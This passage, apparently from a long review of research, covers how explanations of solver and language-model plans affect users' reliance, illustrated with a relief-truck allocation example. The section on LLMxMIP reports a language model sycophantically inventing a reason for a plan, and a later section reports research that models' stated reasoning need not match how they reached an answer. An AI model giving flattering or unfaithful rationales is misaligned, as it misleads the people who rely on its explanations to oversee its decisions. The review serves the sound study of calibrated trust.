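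Still, a coordinator who reads the explanation as a claim to check is in a fairly good position, because the explanation identifies the one fact on which the choice depends. Adding the source and time of that fact, such as a satellite image from yesterday evening, would help the coordinator weigh it against the driver's call. The driver could also be mistaken, so the coordinator shouldn't automatically accept either account.

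Other kinds of private knowledge are harder to uncover. The coordinator may have promised East a delivery, or may know that the crew assigned to West has fallen out with the people there. If the model doesn't represent promises or quarrels, the system can't detect this difference between the coordinator's knowledge and the model, so it can only keep correcting facts that were never in dispute.

The system also has to know what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it did, and acknowledge that people's mental models are hard to obtain. If the system wrongly assumes that the coordinator has heard about the rubble, it will find nothing to explain. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues argue for building explanations around the mistakes people are likely to make. This helps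 when the person is mistaken, but a system that treats the user's up-to-date knowledge as a misconception will argue against the truth.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that the main deficit is in the machine. Autonomous systems, they say, lack the shared situation awareness that teams use to respond to new tasks, and this makes teams less effective in settings such as military command. If they are right, improving the operator's understanding of the situation solves only part of the problem.

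### Sending a correction to the system

The contrastive questions described earlier let a user add requirements but not correct a fact. To act on the driver's call, the coordinator must be able to change East's need from five trucks to four.

Overriding or editing the plan would send the trucks to the right places today, but tomorrow's plan will start from the same mistake unless someone also corrects the underlying number. The method that Jain and colleagues proposed for ARMMAN uses staff judgement to change a system's goals, but it doesn't correct the facts the system works from.

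Reconciliation could in principle run in reverse. The system would take the user's preferred plan as given and search for the smallest change to its own model that would make that plan optimal. This is the same search that produces a counterfactual explanation, except that the result becomes a question:

1. The coordinator proposes North plus East.
2. The system finds two small changes that would make it the best plan: East needs four trucks, or the agency has 11.
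3. It asks whether either is true.
4. The coordinator confirms that four trucks are enough because the road is open. The system updates the figure, solves the problem again and recommends North plus East.

The coordinator wouldn't need to know how the model represents roads or why the detour mattered. But the coordinator could also tell from the questions which answer would produce the preferred plan, and one determined to serve East could say yes whether or not it was true. The agency would need a record of who supplied each correction and on what evidence, and a way to check any that change the plan. The search can also be slow on large problems, as the tests of counterfactual methods showed. None of the experiments on reconciliation or situation awareness described here gave participants a true fact that the system lacked and then measured how often the plan took it into account.

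## Can language models be relied on to explain a plan?

A programmer can change one number to tell the system that the road to East has reopened, but most coordinators have never seen the optimisation model and would rather type a sentence. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write one word after another, can turn that sentence into code and the solver's result back into prose. It can also make up an entire plan itself and give reasons for it. The coordinator sees a few well-written lines in every case, but how far to rely on them depends on which of these jobs the language model did.

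| What the language model does | Relief example | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Translates a question into a change to the problem | "Why not East?" becomes E = 1 | The added requirement and the plan that the solver returns |
| Puts the solver's result into words | "Serving East would reach 60 fewer people" | The solver's figures or the conflict set |
| Invents the plan and its reasons | "Serve East and West, because they are close together" | Whether the plan respects the truck limit, but not whether the stated reason produced it |

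When a language model translates or puts results into words, the solver still makes the plan, so anyone can compare the model's text with the solver's calculations. If the model invents a reason, there is no calculation to compare it with.

### A question at Microsoft

Microsoft uses a solver to decide when and where to install new servers in its data centres. The planners who approve the result know the business but are often not experts in optimisation. They used to send their questions to engineers, and a satisfactory answer could take days. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that now answers the most common questions. A planner might ask, for example, how much more it would cost to install a group of servers a week earlier.

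1. The system adds a few example questions, each with the correct code, and sends everything to the language model.
2. The language model writes code that makes a small change to the optimisation problem. In this case, it requires the servers to arrive a week earlier.
3. The solver finds the best plan that meets the new requirement. This plan serves only as a comparison.
4. The language model states the extra cost in a sentence.

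This is the same method a system uses to answer "Why not East?", except that a language model replaces the question templates. The company can keep its data out of the language model, which would also suit an agency that holds lists of patients or aid recipients.

The system used GPT-4 and was about 90% accurate, according to Simchi-Levi and colleagues. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current model would go wrong. Errors still add up over a long session. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers in a session are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% accuracy, it would be about 90%.

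A wrong translation can be hard to spot because the solver still returns a correct answer to the mistranslated question. Suppose the language model turns "What if we serve East?" into E ≤ 1 when it should be E = 1. E is never more than 1, so the new requirement changes nothing. The solver returns North plus West again, and the language model reports that serving East wouldn't make the plan any worse. The coordinator would notice the mistake if the screen also listed the sites in the new plan, because East wouldn't be among them.

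Some questions have no single correct translation. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example "Can we utilize factory F better?", where "better" could mean more cheaply, with higher output or with steadier output. They suggest training users to ask more precise questions or having the software ask users what they mean. Microsoft's planners also see a list of the types of question the system supports.

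The system saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating the solver's plans. Simchi-Levi and colleagues quote approving comments from planners, but neither these comments nor the time saved shows whether the planners approved better plans or caught more bad ones.

Microsoft also uses a language model to compare each new demand forecast with the previous one. The model writes an email that lists the changes, who made them and what prompted them, and points out possible errors. This work used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. A coordinator with an outdated headcount might find such an email more useful than what-if answers, which all depend on the same headcount.

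Simchi-Levi and colleagues were more cautious about letting a language model write the whole optimisation problem. In their experience, it could handle simple supply chains but not complex industrial ones, and they had no tools for checking a complete optimisation model. Language models have become much more capable since then, but even when one writes the mathematics well, somebody at the agency still has to confirm that the objective is the one the agency wants.

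### Giving the model its reasons

A difference in cost is a single number and is easy to put into a sentence. But explaining why an alternative is impossible may involve ten linked rules, and the language model can leave some out or invent new ones. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) address this in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* with a method called LLMxMIP. It builds the graph of reasons the same way as their earlier method, X-MILP, but then gives the graph as text to a language model, which writes the explanation.

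Their main example is a computing degree that lasts six semesters and starts in autumn. The solver puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 4. The answer depends on a later subject, Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn. It requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming, which both run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who waited until semester 4 to take Programming Fundamentals couldn't take either of them until semester 6, which would leave no autumn semester for Operating Systems Programming.

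The conflict set contains eight rules and the student's request. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the graph, its explanation included all eight rules. When they gave it the same rules as a plain list, its explanation included three and added that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken", which doesn't identify the rule causing the problem.

The student could also have asked why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 3. A plan that put it there would be just as good, so there is no reason, and LLMxMIP reports no conflict. But when the researchers gave a language model only the problem data and the recommended plan, it answered that semester 3 would break the order of prerequisites. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the mistake to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. A "why not" question implies that there is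 a reason, and the model supplied one. The same could happen with the relief trucks if East had 300 people. The two best plans would then tie, but a model asked "Why not East?" could still invent a reason.

The researchers compared the graph with the plain list on 130 questions about degree plans and project schedules. In each cell, the result with the graph comes first.

| Type of plan | Reasons mentioned | Words | Years of education needed to follow the text |
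|---|---|---|---|
| Degree plans | 84% / 64% | 82 / 62 | 20.8 / 20.9 |
| Project schedules | 85% / 69% | 107 / 85 | 15.6 / 16.5 |

The graph helped most when there were at least five reasons. With fewer, GPT-4o could write a complete explanation from the list alone.

Even with the graph, the explanations left out about 15% of the reasons on average. Leaving out even one reason matters, because a conflict set with one member missing is no longer a conflict. For example, an explanation that omits the limit of 10 trucks doesn't show why the agency can't serve both North and East. Software could easily detect missing reasons by checking the text against the full list before anyone reads it. The test didn't count false statements, so an explanation could have scored 100% while including an invented reason.

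The last column is an estimate based on sentence and word length. Long course names probably inflate it, but an explanation that requires almost 21 years of education is a poor fit for undergraduates. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to ask students whether the explanations are satisfying, useful and complete, but those ratings won't show whether students choose better degree plans.

### When the reasons come with the recommendation

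In an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, screeners decided which of 48 proposals for improving access to health care should go on to the next round. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions by 228 screeners. Some decisions were made without AI, some with only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and others with both a recommendation and a written rationale. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision that GPT-4 recommended.

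*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, shows where the rationales made a difference. GPT-4 rejected some proposals on objective criteria, which screeners could check against the application, and others on subjective criteria, which were matters of opinion. The table gives the percentage of proposals that screeners passed, calculated from the paper's regression results.

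| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The rationales had a clear effect only in the last row, where they lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006). Screeners were therefore most easily persuaded when they had the least to check. A relief coordinator can look up whether East needs five trucks, but would find it much harder to check whether West is "better prepared to use the supplies".

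A newer paper on the experiment compared the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel. According to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the paper found that rationales led screeners to follow more of GPT-4's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives". False negatives here are proposals that the screeners rejected but the experts would have kept. The press coverage gives no figure for the increase. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, reports that rationales also reduced the opposite mistake of passing proposals that the experts would have rejected.

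Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. A weak proposal that passes the first round will be reviewed again, but a good one that fails is out of the competition. In relief work, a wrong rejection could leave a village without supplies.

The 2025 paper reports that screeners given rationales made better decisions than those with no AI, but the newer paper, as Wright quotes it, reports better decisions only for recommendations without rationales. Neither found that adding rationales to the recommendations improved decision quality. The comparison is also limited because nobody knows which of the rejected ventures would have succeeded, and the experts could have been wrong about some of them.

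Some screeners still checked despite the rationales. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more in the application were more likely to overrule it. Lane and colleagues see this as a possible sign of closer scrutiny. But the screeners chose how much to click, so those who already disagreed may have spent longer looking for evidence.

MIT Solve has since written, in *Did AI Get It Right?*, that it wasn't ready to use rationales in feedback to applicants. That seems wise, because an applicant could mistake a persuasive but wrong rationale for the real reason for the rejection and rewrite a good proposal to suit it.

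### Do people follow good advice more, or all advice?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used questions with objectively right answers, which the MIT Solve proposals did not have. The researchers asked 320 people to judge either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Each person made 20 decisions with predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

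People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.03). Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. So an explanation can increase reliance even when it isn't written to persuade.

None of the styles made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44 across the four groups). In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Following one more right prediction and one more wrong one leaves a person's score unchanged. Explanations had this effect on reliance even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. However, the participants were laypeople making quick judgements about strangers, and they could not look anything up.

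A later experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had a somewhat better result. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations may have made people more willing to agree with any advice, with a clearer effect when the advice was correct.

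The kind of explanation may matter as well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested 125 high-school graduates on science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The table shows how often they accepted the answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores.

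| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because acceptance of right answers rose much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points in how often they accepted those answers are weak evidence.

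Only explanations that gave arguments for and against an answer clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%), but they achieved this by accepting more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments for and against are the better choice for a coordinator who would rather question a sound plan than send trucks to the wrong place.

Expertise may also protect people from misleading explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which laypeople and physicians made diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations improve laypeople's accuracy overall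 only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, rationales for subjective rejections swayed experts and non-experts about equally. But the "experts" were people connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and that connection may not have helped them check a claim about a particular proposal. The physicians could compare the AI's advice with their own diagnosis. A coordinator who knows the district can similarly check an explanation about roads and headcounts, but not a claim about which of a trillion combinations is best.

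### When the model makes the plan as well

A language model can also do the planning without a solver. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in such a planner and in a conventional one, which searches for a plan by fixed rules. The study used questionnaires and also measured how accurately people evaluated the plans. Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. The language model's explanations helped people evaluate plans more accurately but had little effect on trust, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed their main benefit.

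People could evaluate those plans because the task had clear rules. In other settings, the coordinator may have little except the model's stated reasons to judge a plan by, and these may not be the reasons that produced it. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Palod and colleagues cite research which found that this text need not match the computation inside the model, and that a model can reach correct answers through text that makes no sense to a reader. Leading companies usually show users only a summary of the text, which is even further removed from the computation. A rationale that the model writes after its answer is no more reliable as a record of how it reached that answer.

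Readers can't be expected to notice when an explanation isn't genuine. In one experiment that Palod and colleagues cite, people who saw a single answer trusted it equally whether or not its explanation was genuine. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

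A reason can also be true without having influenced the plan. Suppose a language model recommends East and West "because they are close together". The coordinator can confirm this on a map, but the model might have chosen them because of something else, such as the order of the sites in the question. The coordinator can test this by asking again with only the distance changed. If the model still recommends East and West and gives the same reason, distance probably didn't decide the choice. If the recommendation changes, distance had some influence, although other things may have mattered more.

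This problem is much less serious when a solver makes the plan. "North and East together need 11 trucks, and there are only 10" is a good reason to reject that pair, however the language model came to write it. The coordinator can also have the solver compare its own plan with one the language model invented. The coordinator can then decide whether having East and West close together is worth reaching 60 fewer people, without knowing whether the model chose them for that reason.

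## Does working on the plan together lead to better-placed trust?

A coordinator who dislikes part of a plan may want to change it, not just hear the reasons for it. Some systems only take follow-up questions, while others let the user add or relax requirements, edit the plan, or split the decisions with the system. Designers often hope that people who take part in the planning will learn when to trust the system.

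Working on the plan can have three effects, which are easy to confuse. It can improve the plan, as when a coordinator who knows that families have left North switches to East plus West. It can improve the coordinator's understanding of the system, since someone who learns that it uses old headcounts will know which of tomorrow's plans to doubt. Or it can just make the coordinator feel in control, as it may for one who swaps West for South on a hunch, even though the new plan reaches 80 fewer people. Trust is better placed only if the coordinator gets better at telling sound plans from bad ones.

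### Challenging a plan claim by claim

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) describes a system that defends its plan in a structured conversation. The system builds its answers from argument schemes, templates that link premises to a conclusion. Each scheme comes with critical questions, the standard ways to challenge its premises. The table applies the four questions to the relief trucks.

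| Critical question | What the system must show | Relief example |
|---|---|---|
| Can this plan be a solution? | Each action makes the next one possible, and the goals hold at the end | Ten trucks leave, and North and West end up with supplies |
| Can this action happen? | Its conditions hold at that moment | The convoy can leave for North because six trucks are loaded |
| Can this situation come about? | An earlier action produces it | Six trucks are loaded because the depot crew loaded them |
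| Can this goal be achieved? | An action produces a situation in which the goal holds | Unloading at North gives North its supplies |

After asking the first question, the user can challenge any action, situation or goal in the answer. A user who keeps asking what made an action possible, and what brought that situation about, can trace a delivery back to the starting facts. The method assumes that the user already accepts those facts, so a coordinator who doubts that the depot has ten working trucks can't question it.

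Mahesar and Parsons prove that the system can answer every critical question about a valid plan, so a question it can't answer means the plan is invalid. But "valid" means only that the agency can carry out the plan and that the plan meets its goals. East plus South would pass just as North plus West would, although it reaches 140 fewer people. The system also counts an explanation as acceptable once the coordinator stops asking questions, even if the coordinator stopped because the convoy was leaving. The paper supports the method with proofs and a worked example, but no test on users.

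Freer conversation has had mixed results. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface for explaining an AI's predictions with a dashboard. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly over-relied on it, and conversations run by a language model increased the over-reliance. Including explanations and sources in an answer can also make people less willing to ask a follow-up question, according to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026).

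### Trading one goal for another

A coordinator who has made promises to several sites may want to see which the agency can keep. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2021), in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, tested a tool for this. The user ticks the properties the plan must have, and a planner looks for a plan with all of them. The tool also works out in advance every conflict set among the desirable properties, treating limits such as the number of trucks as fixed. In the truck example, the conflict sets are the three groups of sites already shown to clash with the truck limit, one of which is North and East.

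A session with the relief trucks might go like this:

1. The coordinator ticks North. The planner sends six trucks there and leaves four at the depot.
2. The coordinator asks why West isn't served. The tool answers that it could be, so the coordinator ticks West too.
3. The coordinator asks why East isn't served. The tool answers that serving East would mean giving up North.
4. The coordinator ticks North and East anyway. The planner finds no plan, and the tool shows that the two exclude each other.

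The third answer is also a contrastive explanation, but it holds for every feasible plan. Solving the problem again with East added, as in the earlier comparisons, would produce only one alternative plan. The tool has no measure of how much each site matters, so the coordinator has to decide which site to give up.

The experiment used three tasks: delivering packages with limited fuel, driving a family to its afternoon activities, and planning the work of a Mars rover. Forty people did each task, half with access to the explanations and half without, and many came back for a second or third task. Each property was worth a fixed number of points, which the participants knew but which was not available to the planner. Participants earned £5, plus a bonus of £1.50 to £2.50 if they reached at least 60% of the maximum score.

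People with explanations tended to find better trade-offs. Their advantage was clearest in the family task, where they had to balance 13 properties, such as getting a child to soccer training and bringing grandma's groceries home. It was smaller in the other two tasks, appearing only after 12 minutes in the package task and disappearing after about 21 minutes in the rover task.

These were real choices with money at stake, but the comparison is skewed in favour of the explanations. Eifler and colleagues excluded 11 of the 50 people in the explanation group for never asking a question, but only two of the 36 in the other group, for not doing the task properly. If people who ignore the explanations are also less motivated, removing them would raise the group's average even if the explanations had no effect.

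The researchers interpret the better plans as a sign of better understanding. The participants' own reports offer little support for this, since the two groups were about equally confident that they knew which properties could go together. The study also didn't test whether anyone would notice a fault in the planner's model. When people without explanations listed the questions they would have liked to ask, the most common kind was about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, which a list of conflicts doesn't answer.

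*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tests a newer version in which a language model interprets freely worded questions. Its comparison group of 65 people chose from ready-made questions. No group went without explanations, because an earlier study had already found that such explanations work better than none.

### Overruling the planner in a simulated disaster

The people in these experiments sat at a computer and had nobody else to persuade. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) studied a planning agent in an outdoor game in which players on a university campus rescued targets from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each target needed two players with the right roles, such as a medic or a firefighter. The agent paired the players and assigned their targets to rescue as many targets as possible with little walking. A headquarters team watched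 the cloud, which the players outside couldn't see.

In the first trial, the agent sent its assignments straight to 16 players, who could accept or reject them. Whether they complied depended largely on how much the assignment disrupted what they were doing.

| What the assignment required | Share that players followed |
|---|---|
| Staying with the same partner after finishing a task | 91% |
| Finding a new partner after finishing a task | 50% |
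| Breaking off a task | 22% |

Splitting up a pair could save walking, but the agent's model left out the time players spent arguing about the split and searching for their new partners. Players followed one of the 17 assignments that paired people who were far apart. One pair agreed to ignore the agent altogether after it interrupted them. Some of these refusals were probably sensible, but the players couldn't see that each one made the agent plan again for everyone. Pairs elsewhere on the campus then received new tasks without knowing why.

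Headquarters had little influence in this trial, because it could only send text messages, and players carried out 5 of its 16 instructions. In the second trial, it had to approve every assignment and could edit the plan first. It approved 34 of the agent's 45 assignments unchanged. In one correction, the agent had proposed redirecting two players who were already on their way to a target, because one of them hadn't pressed "accept". The person at headquarters could see them moving, told the agent to keep them on their current task, and asked for a new plan.

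In another intervention, someone at headquarters called the agent's opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two players "died", and only one of the three replacement tasks succeeded. Headquarters also made the opposite mistake at times, quickly approving, without discussion, assignments that broke up pairs for no good reason.

Players accepted 77% of assignments in the second trial, up from 47% in the first, and completed 28 of 39, compared with 21 of 51. But they rescued about the same share of the targets, 70% compared with 72%. Fischer and colleagues warn that the groups were different and that the software had improved between the trials, so the rise in acceptance may not be due to the approval step at headquarters. They observed what people did but did not measure trust.

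### Why plausible plans mislead

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 248 people, that measured both trust and results. Participants used an assistant based on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, which first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone worked through six everyday tasks. The assistant's original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

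The table shows the quality of the plans, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5, and how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Quality: original / edited | Correct: no involvement | Correct: actions only | Correct: plan only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 / 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card payment | 3.0 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 / 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
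| Alarm | 5.0 / 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 / 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 / 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing significantly improved only the worst plan, the one for the currency exchange, and it damaged all three plans that had been correct. Checking the actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan for that task was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who saw the choice could correct it. Averaged over all six tasks, no form of involvement significantly changed how often the result was correct.

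The researchers also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Average scores were 50% or 51% in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also score 50%, and most people came close to that. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan.

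The flawed currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The opening tutorial had explained this rule, but nothing in the plan's wording looked wrong. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The researchers think that the clear, orderly layout misled people. That is plausible, but they didn't test a messier version of the same plans. A relief plan could have the same kind of fault, such as two deliveries listed for one truck at nine o'clock.

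Taking part in the planning didn't change people's general trust in the assistant, as measured by a questionnaire. It made the job more demanding and lowered their confidence in the stage they worked on, but didn't make them better at spotting which plans were wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

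There is some evidence on the other side. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (2020), a paper on interactive route planning, cites a study in which feedback about how the solver was working led to too much trust, while letting people manipulate the solution led to better-calibrated trust. Perhaps people learn more when they can immediately see how a change affects the plan. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, participants had to finish editing before the assistant did anything and couldn't go back to the plan afterwards.

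### Who should decide the hard cases?

Nobody has time to check every decision, so another approach is to give the person only the ones that matter most. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tried this with 72 people, mostly young graduates, who supervised a simulated firefighting robot. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using ratings from an earlier survey. For sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

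6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes before the building may collapse),

with 1.91 taken off if the temperature was below the safety limit and 0.48 if the victim was close to the source of the fire.

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One handed the participant any decision that scored above 3.5, and the more independent one handed over only those above 5. If the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source, the score with 60 minutes left is 3.47, so both versions decide for themselves. With 40 minutes left it is 4.47, so only the first version hands over the decision. With 20 minutes left it is 5.47, so both versions hand it over. Participants could always take a decision back from the robot or return one to it.

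People rated the less independent robot as more ethical and sincere (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7), but not as significantly more capable. They also agreed more with how it divided the decisions and scored higher on a combined measure of control when working with it. The share of victims rescued did not differ significantly. Only 53% of people noticed any difference between the two versions, although the less independent one handed over 71% of decisions and the other 19%.

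Explanations changed what people did but not how much they trusted the robot. Some participants saw only the predicted sensitivity, some also saw which factors had raised it, and others saw the possible consequences of each option. Those who saw consequences took significantly more decisions away from the robot, especially the sensitive ones. A relief system could similarly warn that leaving out South would mean a second week without a delivery, which may prompt the coordinator to review that choice personally.

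Participants often didn't step in even when they were allowed to. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with a robot deciding once the sensitivity passed about 4.2. When the more independent robot kept decisions above that level, participants took over only 27% of them. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend giving people more of the decisions from the start. Their study can't show that people decided better than the robot would have, because these cases had no agreed right answer.

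### When there are two minutes to decide

Emergency doctors face decisions that an expert can later mark right or wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers heard a report of about 90 seconds on each case, then had 30 seconds to finish answering. They had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the key facts as they came in and marked abnormal values. In the other six, the display also gave a recommendation at the end, which was right 75% of the time.

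| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no support | 1.26 times as high | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 times as high | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.15 |

Only the full support, which included the recommendation, was clearly better than no support. It did not differ significantly from the other kind of support, so the result doesn't show that the recommendation made the difference. The providers were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right (p = 0.47), which suggests they did not rely on it too heavily but also makes it harder to see how it helped. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared.

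The display didn't slow anyone down, but advice is hard to time. Early advice can still change what a team does, but it rests on fewer facts. By the time the system has all the facts, the team may have committed to a plan, just as a coordinator may have already loaded the trucks. Designers sometimes deliberately make users think before showing them advice, and here the pace of the emergency had much the same effect.

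Being able to overrule advice didn't always make providers feel in control either. Twelve of them said they ignored the recommendations, while others valued them as a check. Some worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they went against the system. A junior surgeon expected to find it especially hard to disagree. An agency that wants its coordinators to correct plans would have to make clear that it won't punish reasonable overrides.

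Involving people more heavily takes more time. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people who worked on both the plan and the actions took long enough that the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30. In the disaster game, the person who rewrote the opening plan spent 30 seconds on it while the players waited, and made it worse. The useful correction, keeping two players on their task and replanning, took 24 seconds from the first request to approval, and the players did not have to stop.

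Fischer and colleagues suggest that the agent could simulate an edited plan and comment on likely problems before anyone acts on it. For a small allocation plan, this would add almost no delay. A coordinator who swaps West for South would see that the new plan reaches 80 fewer people, and could still go ahead for a reason not captured in the system. Like the system's other comparisons, the warning wouldn't reveal that a headcount was outdated.

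## Does users' confidence follow the system's actual reliability?

A coordinator whose trust is justified accepts sound plans and changes or rejects flawed ones, so a fair test must count both kinds of decision. Suppose two users review the same 100 recommended plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Flawed plans accepted (of 20) | 14 | 4 |
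| Agreement with the system | 90 | 72 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 20% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% |

The last two rows use these formulas:

overreliance rate = flawed plans accepted ÷ all flawed plans

underreliance rate = sound plans rejected ÷ all sound plans

User A agrees with the system more often, but User B makes more correct decisions. B catches 16 of the flawed plans, while A catches only 6. Someone who accepted all 100 plans without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, so A's checking adds very little.

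B's lead depends on how common flawed plans are. If each user kept accepting sound and flawed plans at their current rates, but fewer than one plan in six were flawed, A would make more correct decisions. The total also counts all mistakes equally. A accepts 10 more flawed plans than B and rejects 8 fewer sound ones, so A's decisions are better only if a wrong rejection does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a wrong acceptance.

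A questionnaire about trust or satisfaction wouldn't reveal the 14 flawed plans that A accepted, and it wouldn't predict very well how often users agree with the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance was lower among people who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the system's explanations. A designer who chose the interface with the highest trust scores could therefore be choosing the one whose users check the evidence least.

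### Before and after the advice

User A agreed with the system 90 times but might have chosen many of the same plans alone, so the agreements don't show that the system influenced A. Researchers therefore often ask people to decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it to calculate a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. This doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that does, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

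relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Suppose that in 25 cases a coordinator starts with the wrong plan and the system has the right one. The coordinator switches in 20 of them, so relative AI reliance is 80%. In another 10 cases the coordinator starts with the right plan and the system has the wrong one. The coordinator keeps the right plan in 4 of them, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Someone who always switched to the system's plan would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so both numbers must be high for a good result.

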